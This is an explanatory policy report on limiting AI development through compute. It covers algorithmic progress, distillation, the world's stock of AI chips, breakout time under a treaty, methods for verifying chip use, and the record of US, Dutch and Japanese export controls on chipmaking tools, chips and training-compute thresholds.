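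Mertens and colleagues also found that hardware matters most for the best models, where computation explained 80 to 90 percent of performance in their data. The computation used for the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold, while methods shared by all developers made training 7.5 times as efficient.

This supports rules about who can build the most advanced models, but a terrorist group doesn't need to keep up with the leaders. If today's best models could help someone make a biological weapon, an equally capable model could still do so once it fitted on 16 chips, even though the leaders would have better models by then.

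Large developers would normally discover a dangerous ability years before small ones could reproduce it, and governments could still use that time to prepare defenses. They would have about eight years if algorithmic efficiency improved 3-fold a year, but only about three years if it improved 20-fold a year.

### Would less hardware also slow the research?

Researchers need computation to test new methods. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Others may prove valuable only in large experiments. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware could slow both the discovery and use of better methods.

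*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better methods help only if developers have enough computation to use them. In that case, if developers stopped adding computation, their models would improve for a while and then stop. But the paper also suggests that researchers facing a long-term limit might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do. Past progress may overstate how much research depends on large clusters, because the leading companies had little reason to avoid using them.

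Historical estimates differ on how much of the progress in AI depended on growth in computation. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 points a year on the study's scale, and that better methods alone would have added about 0.3. On those figures, more than half of the progress at the frontier would have happened even if training runs had stopped growing. Mertens and colleagues found that growth in computation could account for all of the improvement from the best models at the start of their data to the best at the end.

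The difference arises partly because Ho and colleagues assume that gains don't depend on scale. If the gains really came from larger runs, this assumption makes methods look more important than they are. Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025, soon after reasoning models appeared. According to Ho, models have since improved without much growth in training computation. A freeze would probably slow progress in the best models considerably, but it isn't safe to assume that progress would stop.

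AI systems that do research themselves could change this quickly. Ho thinks a shortage of computation would probably prevent the most extreme acceleration, but he sees about a 15 percent chance that automated research would improve efficiency 100,000-fold in a year. At that rate, the drop from 100,000 chips to 16 would take about nine months.

### Distillation spreads abilities cheaply

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance and took 3 percent of the computation.

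Much of this saving appears only because the total for the student's training run leaves out the computation that went into the teacher. Ho and colleagues have reason to exclude distilled models, since they want to know how much computation a capability takes when a developer can't build on an existing model. Scher includes them because the teachers exist and developers will use them. For a rule about catch-up, Scher's choice makes more sense, unless the rule also restricts access to the teachers.

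MIRI's agreement would let people keep using existing models that exceed its limit, such as DeepSeek-R1. If distilling that model took the same share of its original training compute as distilling BERT did, the run would use about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP (3 percent of 4 × 10²⁴) and would still need approval. A more efficient method might bring the run below 10²² FLOP, where nobody would check it.

Distillation is less of a threat to a limit on the most advanced models. A student model can approach its teacher's abilities, but someone has to train the teacher first. A treaty that stopped larger training runs would therefore also limit what anyone could distill.

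The owner of a powerful teacher model can make distillation harder by restricting access to it. Scher mentions a report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. This approach requires controlling who can use a model rather than who owns chips, and it doesn't work for models that anyone can download.

### Computation spent after training

Developers can also improve results by using more computation when a model runs (inference), as reasoning models do. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that reasoning improved early models' results on some science and math tests about as much as ten times more training computation would have. By that estimate, a reasoning model trained at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could perform on those tests like a model without reasoning trained with 10²⁵ FLOP.

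Scher thinks the additional inference usually costs too little to stop a dangerous user. He cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. His critic replied that cost does matter for the most valuable tasks models can currently do. The cost is also falling. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that better algorithms make inference about 3 times as efficient every year.

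Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Barnett also notes that if a dangerous task needed a very large amount of inference, it might be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. A limit on cluster size would then restrict both training and use.

A training limit therefore works best if governments introduce it before anyone has trained a dangerous model. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, so a copy fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Once someone had trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to check what existing chips were running, even in clusters of fewer than 16 H100s.

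## Do the chips already in use defeat limits on new construction?

If governments stopped all work on new fabs and data centers tomorrow, the world would still have tens of millions of H100-equivalents, far more than a violator would need for one forbidden training run. Long lead times would protect an agreement only if governments also found the existing chips and monitored or removed them.

### How many chips there are and who owns them

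Epoch AI estimated the world's stock at 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, a repost of its June analysis. If the stock has since grown as fast as deliveries, by a factor of 2.5 a year, it reached about 37 million by the end of November:

20.2 million × 2.5^(8/12) ≈ 37 million

This could be too high. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in deliveries has slowed further since 2024, though they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. It could also be too low, since the stock tripled in 2025.

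Epoch AI reports that the five companies that own most of this hardware increased their share from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone held the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total. This implies a total of about 20 million by the end of 2025, three months before the date of the March estimate, so even the best public totals are approximate.

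Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of AI computing power, less than any of the largest US owners. The newsletter *Weekly* quotes a New York Times figure that they held about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's count of where chips ended up puts China's share at about 10 percent. Smuggling may explain much of the difference, because the ownership count leaves out smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would bring China to 1.8 million, about 9 percent of the 20 million total.

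Declarations from five companies would cover most of the world's capacity, which would help an inspectorate start its register. The remaining 29 percent, almost 11 million H100-equivalents by the November estimate, belongs to Chinese companies, xAI and a large group of owners that Epoch AI does not break down. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also doesn't track where the chips are, and many owners rent them out.

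### New chips soon outnumber old ones

If growth continues at 2.5 times a year, the chips made after a rule takes effect will soon outnumber those made before it:

new capacity ÷ old capacity = 2.5ᵗ − 1

Here t is the number of years since the rule took effect. The ratio reaches 1 after about nine months. If deliveries instead stayed at their latest quarterly level, reaching 1 would take about 15 months.

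It might therefore seem enough to track only new chips. Scher and colleagues reply, as Barnett does, that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Suppose inspectors tracked every new chip but missed 1 percent of the November stock, or 370,000 H100-equivalents:

| Years after the rule takes effect | World stock, in millions of H100-equivalents | Missed chips as a share of the stock |
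|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 1% |
| 1 | 93 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 231 | 0.16% |
| 3 | 578 | 0.06% |

The share falls quickly, but the 370,000 missed chips have as much computing power as before. At 50 percent utilization and 16-bit precision, they could repeat Grok 4's training in about a month.

That would require one party to hold all the missed chips and connect them. Chips that inspectors overlooked would more likely belong to many owners in different countries, so the total overstates the danger. Still, a single government could hold a large part of them. Scher and colleagues don't think a voluntary register would be enough, because some owners would refuse to take part and the United States and China would each suspect the other of holding chips back.

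### How long old chips stay useful

A freeze on new chips would shrink the stock only as old chips failed. AI chips generally last several years, according to Epoch AI, though the exact lifetime is disputed. Many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

Epoch AI found that the median time between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with individual designs ranging from 2.3 to 4.5 years. The median for all notable models was closer to two years. These figures reflect how soon developers move to better chips, so they don't show whether the chips already in use would defeat limits on new construction. Under a freeze, developers would have no better chips to move to and could keep using the old ones until they broke.

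Suppose every chip lasted exactly five years, the lifetime that one participant in the *AI 2040* discussion assumed. Because the stock has grown so fast, most of it is young:

share still working t years after a freeze = 1 − 2.5^−(5 − t)

By this formula, 94 percent of the capacity would remain after two years, 84 percent after three and 60 percent after four. Sixty percent of the November stock is about 22 million H100-equivalents, more than the world had in March 2026. In practice some chips would fail early and others would last longer, so the final drop would be more gradual. But a government would have to wait about as long for the chips to wear out as it takes to build and fill a new fab.

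### Breakout time with and without the chips

Breakout time is how long a party that abandons or violates an agreement would need to reach the forbidden capability. If it already knows how to train the model, breakout time has three parts:

breakout time = time to obtain chips + time to install them + time to train

The first two parts depend on what the agreement removed.

| What the agreement does | Source of the violator's chips | Delay before training |
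|---|---|---|
| Stops new fabs but leaves chips running | Its own data centers | Almost none |
| Removes chips but leaves fabs running | Existing fabs, if it controls any | Several months |
| Removes chips and fabs | New fabs, with machines it can still buy | 4–5 years |
| Removes chips, fabs and the makers of the machines | A rebuilt supply chain | "A decade or more", according to Scher and colleagues |

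Stopping new fabs would not even freeze the stock, because existing fabs would keep making chips.

Training takes little time on hardware that is already running. Suppose a dangerous model took ten times as much computation as Grok 4, or 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Colossus 2, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, could train it in about 11 weeks at 50 percent utilization. Alibaba's Zhangbei site, at its January 2026 size, would need two and a half years. But China could finish in about ten months if it connected a tenth of the chips on its territory, assuming it has 10 percent of the November stock. The United States would finish much sooner, and both countries would finish years before anyone could complete a new fab.

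Other countries have less time than this to respond, because they first have to notice:

time to respond = breakout time − time to notice

A training run on Colossus 2 could start and finish between two of the 90-day register updates in MIRI's draft agreement. This is why Scher and colleagues would give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips. If a country openly expelled the inspectors, other countries would know at once but would still have only weeks to act. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that detecting secret violations does nothing to prevent open ones.

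If an agreement removed existing chips and fabs, inspectors could take a year to notice a new fab and other governments would still have three or four years to respond. This is the clearest benefit of long construction times, but it depends on removing the chips thoroughly. A party that kept 370,000 H100-equivalents could complete the same run in about ten months without building anything.

### What inspectors can establish at declared sites

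*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, separates the task of finding out where the chips are from that of checking that known chips aren't performing a large training run. To keep track of where chips are, inspectors could visit data centers immediately, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave.

Servers around the world could also estimate a chip's location by timing its replies to their signals. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so if a server gets a reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a signal, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. This would reveal only the chip's general location and spare the owner a visit. But each chip would need a secret key to prove its identity, and current chips probably don't protect such keys well enough.

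To check how owners use their chips, inspectors could ask for a record of every job and verify enough of it to show that too little time remained for a forbidden run. With a low limit, this leaves almost no room for error. At 50 percent utilization, an H100 would need this many hours to perform 10²⁴ operations:

10²⁴ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.5 × 3,600) ≈ 562,000 chip-hours

A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year, and a forbidden run would take about 0.06 percent of them. To rule one out, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9 percent of the site's chip-hours. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, they could leave 6 percent unexplained. MIRI's low limit guards better against unexpectedly capable models, but it is much harder to verify.

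Scher and Thiergart judge the main methods as follows:

| Method | Purpose | Their judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and cameras | Keep declared chips in place | Possible immediately, with access to the site |
| Location reports from chips | Show roughly where a chip is | Probably needs better chip security |
| Repeating part of the declared work | Check the owner's records | "A tall order", because both sides must trust the computers that repeat it |
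| Measuring the chips' power use | Tell training from other work | Probably difficult, but perhaps feasible with temporary access to the code |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Prevent large training runs | Probably possible with minor changes to existing technology |
| A secure processor beside each chip | Check or restrict the chip's work | One version could probably be ready for existing chips within about two years |
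| Interviews and whistleblower programs | Check many kinds of claims | Likely to be effective, with strong precedent |

Slow connections between groups of chips can prevent training while still letting the chips answer users, because training requires far more communication. In one example, 128 chips would have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text of a model's answers, but not the large updates that chips exchange during training. Inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. But an owner who expelled the inspectors could replace the connections, so slow connections increase breakout time only by the time needed to replace them.

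Owners could add the separate secure processor to chips they already have, which could shorten the wait for monitoring technology. Ansari's review of hardware mechanisms allows four years for enough new chips with built-in meters to reach users. Inspectors would still need to know where the existing chips are.

Scher and Thiergart also recommend early work on chips that can only run finished models. If all new chips were of this kind and the total stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would make up 84 percent of it within two years. People could then use more AI without any increase in the hardware for training, but the old chips could still be used to train models.

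Scher and Thiergart think countries could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, if governments had the political will and the monitored countries cooperated to some degree. They expect most of their proposed methods to need years of research, and expect countries to use inspections until those methods are ready.

### Finding undeclared chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centers. Only a few companies make the chips, and developers may learn to split a training run among so many small sites that finding any one of them would reveal little. Inspectors could compare production records with declarations:

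missing chips = chips produced − chips declared − chips destroyed

Public data are too imprecise for this. Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for Google's TPU chips runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a gap about 14 times the capacity of the first Colossus. Chipmakers know how many chips they have sold, so an inspectorate with access to their records could make a much more precise estimate.

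Records become less useful once chips have changed hands. Epoch AI relies heavily on public indictments and press reports to estimate how many chips smugglers have moved into China. Its estimate is somewhat higher than those of other researchers, though the ranges overlap. Indictments come after the smuggling, so they are better evidence of how chips were lost in the past than of where they are now.

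Satellite images and permits have helped more with large sites. Epoch AI's database of data centers covered 26 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026 and, according to Epoch AI, 44 percent by September. The increase shows how much a small organization can find with more effort. It is weaker evidence about secret sites, because Epoch AI finds many of its data centers through company announcements, news reports and social media, and the owner of a secret site wouldn't announce it. Intelligence agencies do have more images and other sources.

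Power data are also useful mainly for large sites. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a data center draws about twice the rated power of its chips, or 1.4 kilowatts for each H100. The table shows how long undeclared sites of different power would need for a forbidden run, again at 50 percent utilization.

| H100s at the site | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
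| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 23 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 2 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 6 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000,000 | 1,400 megawatts | 34 minutes | 12 days |

A site with 10,000 chips would take more than three years to complete a training run as large as Grok 4's. If only runs that large were dangerous, intelligence agencies would have that long to find the site once training started, and Scher and colleagues think they could probably detect one of that size. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, even a site with 1,000 chips would only have to stay hidden for about three weeks to reach the limit.

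Better training methods would also shorten the longer periods. If the computation needed to match Grok 4's abilities fell tenfold in a year, the operator of 10,000 H100s could wait a year for the new methods and then train for four months. Agencies would have 16 months to find the site instead of three years.

Inspectors should have much longer to find an undeclared fab, because fabs take years to build. A small laboratory is harder to notice. The Shenzhen team's EUV prototype had reportedly existed for most of a year before the public learned of it, though foreign intelligence agencies may have known sooner.

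## How long have rules on tools, chips and training compute lasted?

The Netherlands has kept ASML from selling EUV chipmaking machines to China since 2019. US limits on chip exports have changed repeatedly since they began in 2022, and the first US threshold for training compute lasted less than 15 months. This record seems to favor rules on the slowest part of the supply chain, but only weakly, because more of the rules changed for political reasons than for technological ones.

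### Eight rules and why they changed

The table gives the main cause of each change. "Technology" means that better methods or machines changed what a limit achieved. "Evasion" means that companies found a way around the limit, legally or not. "Politics" covers elections, lobbying, diplomacy and changes in what a government wants. Only technology is directly relevant to choosing which physical thing a rule should target, because companies look for gaps and governments can lose interest whatever the target is.

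| Target | Rule | Start | Changes and main cause | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | No EUV machines for China | 2019, after US pressure from 2018 | None | In force |
| Tools | US, Dutch and Japanese controls on DUV machines and other tools | October 2022 (US), 2023 (allies) | 2023–2024: extended (technology and evasion) | In force, with a bill to extend them close to passing |
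| Chips | US performance limits on exports to China | October 2022 | October 2023: new measures of performance (evasion)<br>2025: H20 restricted, then allowed (politics)<br>January 2026: H200 allowed case by case (politics)<br>November 2026: rented chips covered (evasion) | In force, though Nvidia has stopped the H200 sales that the rules allow |
| Chips | US diffusion framework for exports worldwide | January 2025 | May 2025: enforcement dropped (politics) | Mostly rescinded in November 2026 |
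| Training compute | 10²⁶ FLOP in Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | January 2025: revoked (politics) | Repealed |
| Training compute | 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act | Law in 2024, duties from August 2025 | None apparent | In force |
| Training compute | 10²⁶ FLOP in California's SB 53 | January 2026 | None | In force |
| Training compute | 10²⁶ FLOP in New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 | Amended before taking effect (politics) | Takes effect in January 2027 |

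### Seven years without EUV sales to China

In *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on export controls, gave Congress a history of the tool rules. It starts in 2018, when the United States put the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List and cut it off from American tools. In 2019, under heavy US pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The ban has stayed in place through two changes of US president.

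The EUV ban has needed no revision partly because its limit is zero. ASML's machines have become much faster since 2019, so a cap on their number would have become looser, but a country that isn't allowed to buy any gains nothing from the added speed. The ban is therefore better evidence that outright bans last than that caps do.

A rule can also stay in force but become less effective. The EUV ban was still in place when SMIC produced 7 nm chips with DUV machines in 2022. McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that China still could not make 5 nm chips without EUV, and in April 2026 the American Enterprise Institute described SMIC's 5 nm process as in development. The ban has probably delayed China by years, but it needed further rules on older machines.

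### The DUV rules came late

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States would try to keep "as large of a lead as possible" over China in chipmaking, having previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced limits on AI chips and on a wider range of chipmaking tools. It also stopped Americans from servicing equipment at advanced Chinese fabs.

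The United States could not close the DUV route alone, because only Dutch and Japanese companies make the most important machines. The three governments reportedly reached an informal agreement in January 2023. The Netherlands then began requiring licenses for advanced immersion machines, but extended the requirement to more of them only in September 2024, almost two years after the US rule.

Chinese chipmakers used the delay to stockpile. The American Enterprise Institute reports that they bought 70 percent of the DUV immersion machines ASML sold in 2024. Negotiators therefore can't count on slow supply to give them time. Immersion machines are complex, and ASML makes about 90 percent of them, yet Chinese buyers acquired a large stock while three friendly governments coordinated their rules.

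In December 2024, BIS restricted software that makes DUV machines better at repeated patterning. Chinese engineers have reportedly written their own since then.

The allies' rules also still differed. According to McGuire, Dutch and Japanese companies could still maintain machines at advanced Chinese fabs in late 2025, sell those fabs less advanced tools and supply parts to Chinese toolmakers. American companies could not do any of this for most of the same customers, so they lost some business to allied competitors. McGuire's claim that the controls have worked warrants some caution because he helped develop the US policy and wants stricter controls.

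The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give the allies 150 days to match US restrictions. After that, BIS could apply US rules to foreign machines that contain American technology. In November the Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. Some critics think the bill could backfire, because Chinese chipmakers might take their machines apart and copy them.

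By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that, as a concession to toolmakers, the bill would let companies service restricted machines in China with US permission. An earlier version would have banned such work.

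In 2026 China adopted decrees that it can use to resist foreign sanctions. They threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with the sanctions. If the MATCH Act passes, ASML may have to break either American or Chinese rules.

### Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit the limits

The chip limits of October 2022 depended on how fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. The law firm Covington (2022) gives the second limit as 600 gigabytes per second. A designer could therefore slow the connections, keep the calculating speed unchanged and sell the chip legally. Nvidia developed the A800 and H800 for China to comply with the rule.

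BIS announced a revision a year later, and it took effect in November 2023, so the original formula lasted 13 months. Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the connection speed criterion and restricted any chip that exceeded either the existing performance limit or a new limit on performance density, which is computing performance divided by chip area. BIS cited public comments, recent technological developments and its own analysis. But officials said the density limit would cover the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily, so BIS probably made the change mainly to stop evasion.

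Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. It calculates much more slowly than an H100 but has fast memory for running finished models. In April 2025 the US government required a license for the chip, and in July it told Nvidia that licenses would be granted. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The license requirement was partly about technology, because the existing limits did not cover memory speed, but the reversal was political, since the chip had not changed.

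### The H200 and the limits of a license

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would refuse a license and began reviewing applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included independent testing in the United States and a limit on shipments to China, set at half the number that went to US customers.

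Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, defended the decision, arguing that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". He had a point, since Nvidia's Blackwell chips were a generation ahead of the H200, and a limit written for the best chips of 2022 now also covered an older product. A fixed performance limit falls further behind the best chips every year, which gives sellers a reason to ask for a higher one. But Nvidia had also lobbied for months, and the existence of better chips elsewhere did not make the H200 less useful to a Chinese AI company.

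By November 2026, around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because China restricts their import to encourage the use of domestic chips. The H200 is as fast as the H100 at calculations, so these chips equal just over half of the 1.16 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies held at the end of 2025. Decisions by two governments about these finished chips could therefore change China's computing capacity quickly and by a large amount. A change in the EUV rule would take much longer to do so, because China would first have to install the machines and produce chips.

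Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, where sales had reached $2.4 billion in the latest quarter. It gave no reason, but was under growing scrutiny over its dealings with China. Two more bills attached to the defense package would tighten the rules again. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced chips.

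### A worldwide framework and a gap for rented chips

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. It set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with terms that varied by group of countries, and also covered the weights of some AI models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that the Trump administration began to withdraw it on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply. Industry and US allies had protested. BIS didn't formally remove most of the framework until November 2026, so the rule stayed in the regulations for 18 months without being enforced.

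The framework's short life shows that a rule covering the whole world creates more opponents than a ban on sales to one country, and an international treaty would face similar resistance. It is not evidence of whether chips were a good target.

Meanwhile, Chinese companies had found that they could apparently rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as companies there built data centers that served Chinese customers. An October 2023 rule had banned exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not clearly apply to companies that only used the chips remotely.

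The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 does apply to them. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives circumvention through data centers in third countries as the reason. A license is necessary for chips in a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). In H100s, at 15,824 each, this comes to:

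12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

MIRI's draft treaty sets a limit of 10²⁴ operations, which 758 H100s could perform in about a month at 50 percent utilization. Linked data centers count as one, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among them.

BIS maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier data centers contestable. Providers that already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a license. Evasion had lasted about three years before BIS acted, compared with the year it took to respond to Nvidia's redesigned chips. Regulators can read a new chip's specifications but may not know who is using a data center abroad.

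### Training-compute thresholds are still young

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Grok 4, which was trained with about five times that much computation, came out later that year. The order therefore ended before better methods and larger training runs had tested its threshold much.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. The European Commission has to amend this threshold when necessary. The law's examples of reasons to do so, quoted by Harned, include better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission doesn't appear to have changed the threshold so far.

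The effect of a compute threshold can change even if the number stays the same. EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the lowest of the common estimates, it falls by a factor of 27 in three years. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2026 would then be as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in December 2023, and a developer could match the abilities that originally took 10²⁵ FLOP with about 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

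Harned also describes how a company might avoid the EU threshold by training a large model outside the EU, never offering it there, and distilling it into a smaller one that stays below 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission could still classify the smaller model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its benchmark results, but someone would first have to test it.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and requires the largest of them to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A state agency must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature decides whether to adopt them. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold. The governor signed it on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's law.

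The EU and California laws are too recent to show how long such thresholds last. The EU's duties have applied for 16 months and California's for 11. The legal process for changing a threshold may also affect how long it stays useful. The European Commission can change its threshold faster than California can, but it can also choose not to.

### Politics changed more rules than technology did

Politics was the main cause of five of the eight changes in the table, and evasion was the main cause of two. Technology was a main cause only of the extension to more DUV machines and related tools, and evasion contributed to that change too. Some changes could be classified differently, because the H200 decision followed a real advance in chips and the October 2023 revision also addressed technical developments. But none of these rules was repealed mainly because technology had overtaken it.

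The EUV ban has lasted about seven years, while the original chip formula lasted 13 months and the diffusion framework had effectively ended after four. The ban is the only one of the eight rules to reach the five and a half to eight years that a treaty with meters on chips might need before it works fully. But the comparison is between a ban on a type of machine and shorter-lived rules, most of which set numerical limits.

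The tool and chip controls that the United States introduced in October 2022 are a fairer comparison because they began at the same time under the same government. BIS had to revise both within about a year. After that, the government mostly tightened the tool rules, while it tightened the chip rules, loosened them for the H20 and H200, and tightened them again for rented chips. This suggests that tool rules are politically more stable. One reason may be that Nvidia earns money from every chip it is allowed to sell to China, whereas American toolmakers that have lost Chinese customers have reason to want the same restrictions on their foreign competitors.

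Eight rules are also a small sample, and some of the changes are related. Executive Order 14110 and the diffusion framework ended after the same US election. If Biden's party had won, both might have remained in force, and rules on chips and training compute would look more durable even though the technology was the same.

### Is one allied supplier the reason?

The simplest explanation for why the EUV ban has lasted so long is that only one firm, ASML, makes the machines. The United States had to persuade only the Dutch government, an ally, and no other country could sell China a substitute. The United States also had leverage, because ASML depends on advanced parts that only American firms make.

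On this explanation, the ban lasted because of who controls the supply, and fab construction times had little to do with it. How hard the machines are to copy does matter, because it keeps other suppliers out of the market. McGuire makes the same argument about chipmaking tools in general, where five companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have 80 to 85 percent of the world market.

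Dutch controls on immersion DUV machines came late and left gaps, even though ASML has a dominant position in that market too and the Netherlands is a US ally. This is probably because more of ASML's revenue was at stake. The EUV ban cost the company only possible future sales, since China had never received an EUV machine. Further DUV restrictions threatened existing sales, and by 2024 China accounted for more than a third of ASML's revenue. China had also already built up a stock of DUV machines.

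The Dutch government therefore restricted EUV exports before a trade existed. This would be hard to repeat with AI chips, which companies around the world already own by the million. Governments could still try it with High-NA machines or a future type of lithography, before many countries depend on them.

The ban is also vulnerable because it depends on one supplier. The Dutch government could end it with a single decision, although the United States might then use its control over parts to stop the sales. The dispute over the MATCH Act shows that even close allies disagree about how far these controls should go.

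A mutual limit would also change the incentives that have kept the EUV ban in place. ASML can't sell EUV machines to China, but it can sell as many as it can make to TSMC, Samsung, Intel and other customers, and the United States keeps its lead. Under a treaty that limited AI hardware everywhere, ASML would lose sales to its best customers and the United States would face the same restrictions as China. But China never agreed to the EUV ban and has spent years trying to escape it. If it joined a treaty that also limited the United States, it might have less reason to build its own machines and might admit inspectors. None of the rules in the table is an agreement between rivals to limit themselves, so they provide no evidence for either possibility.
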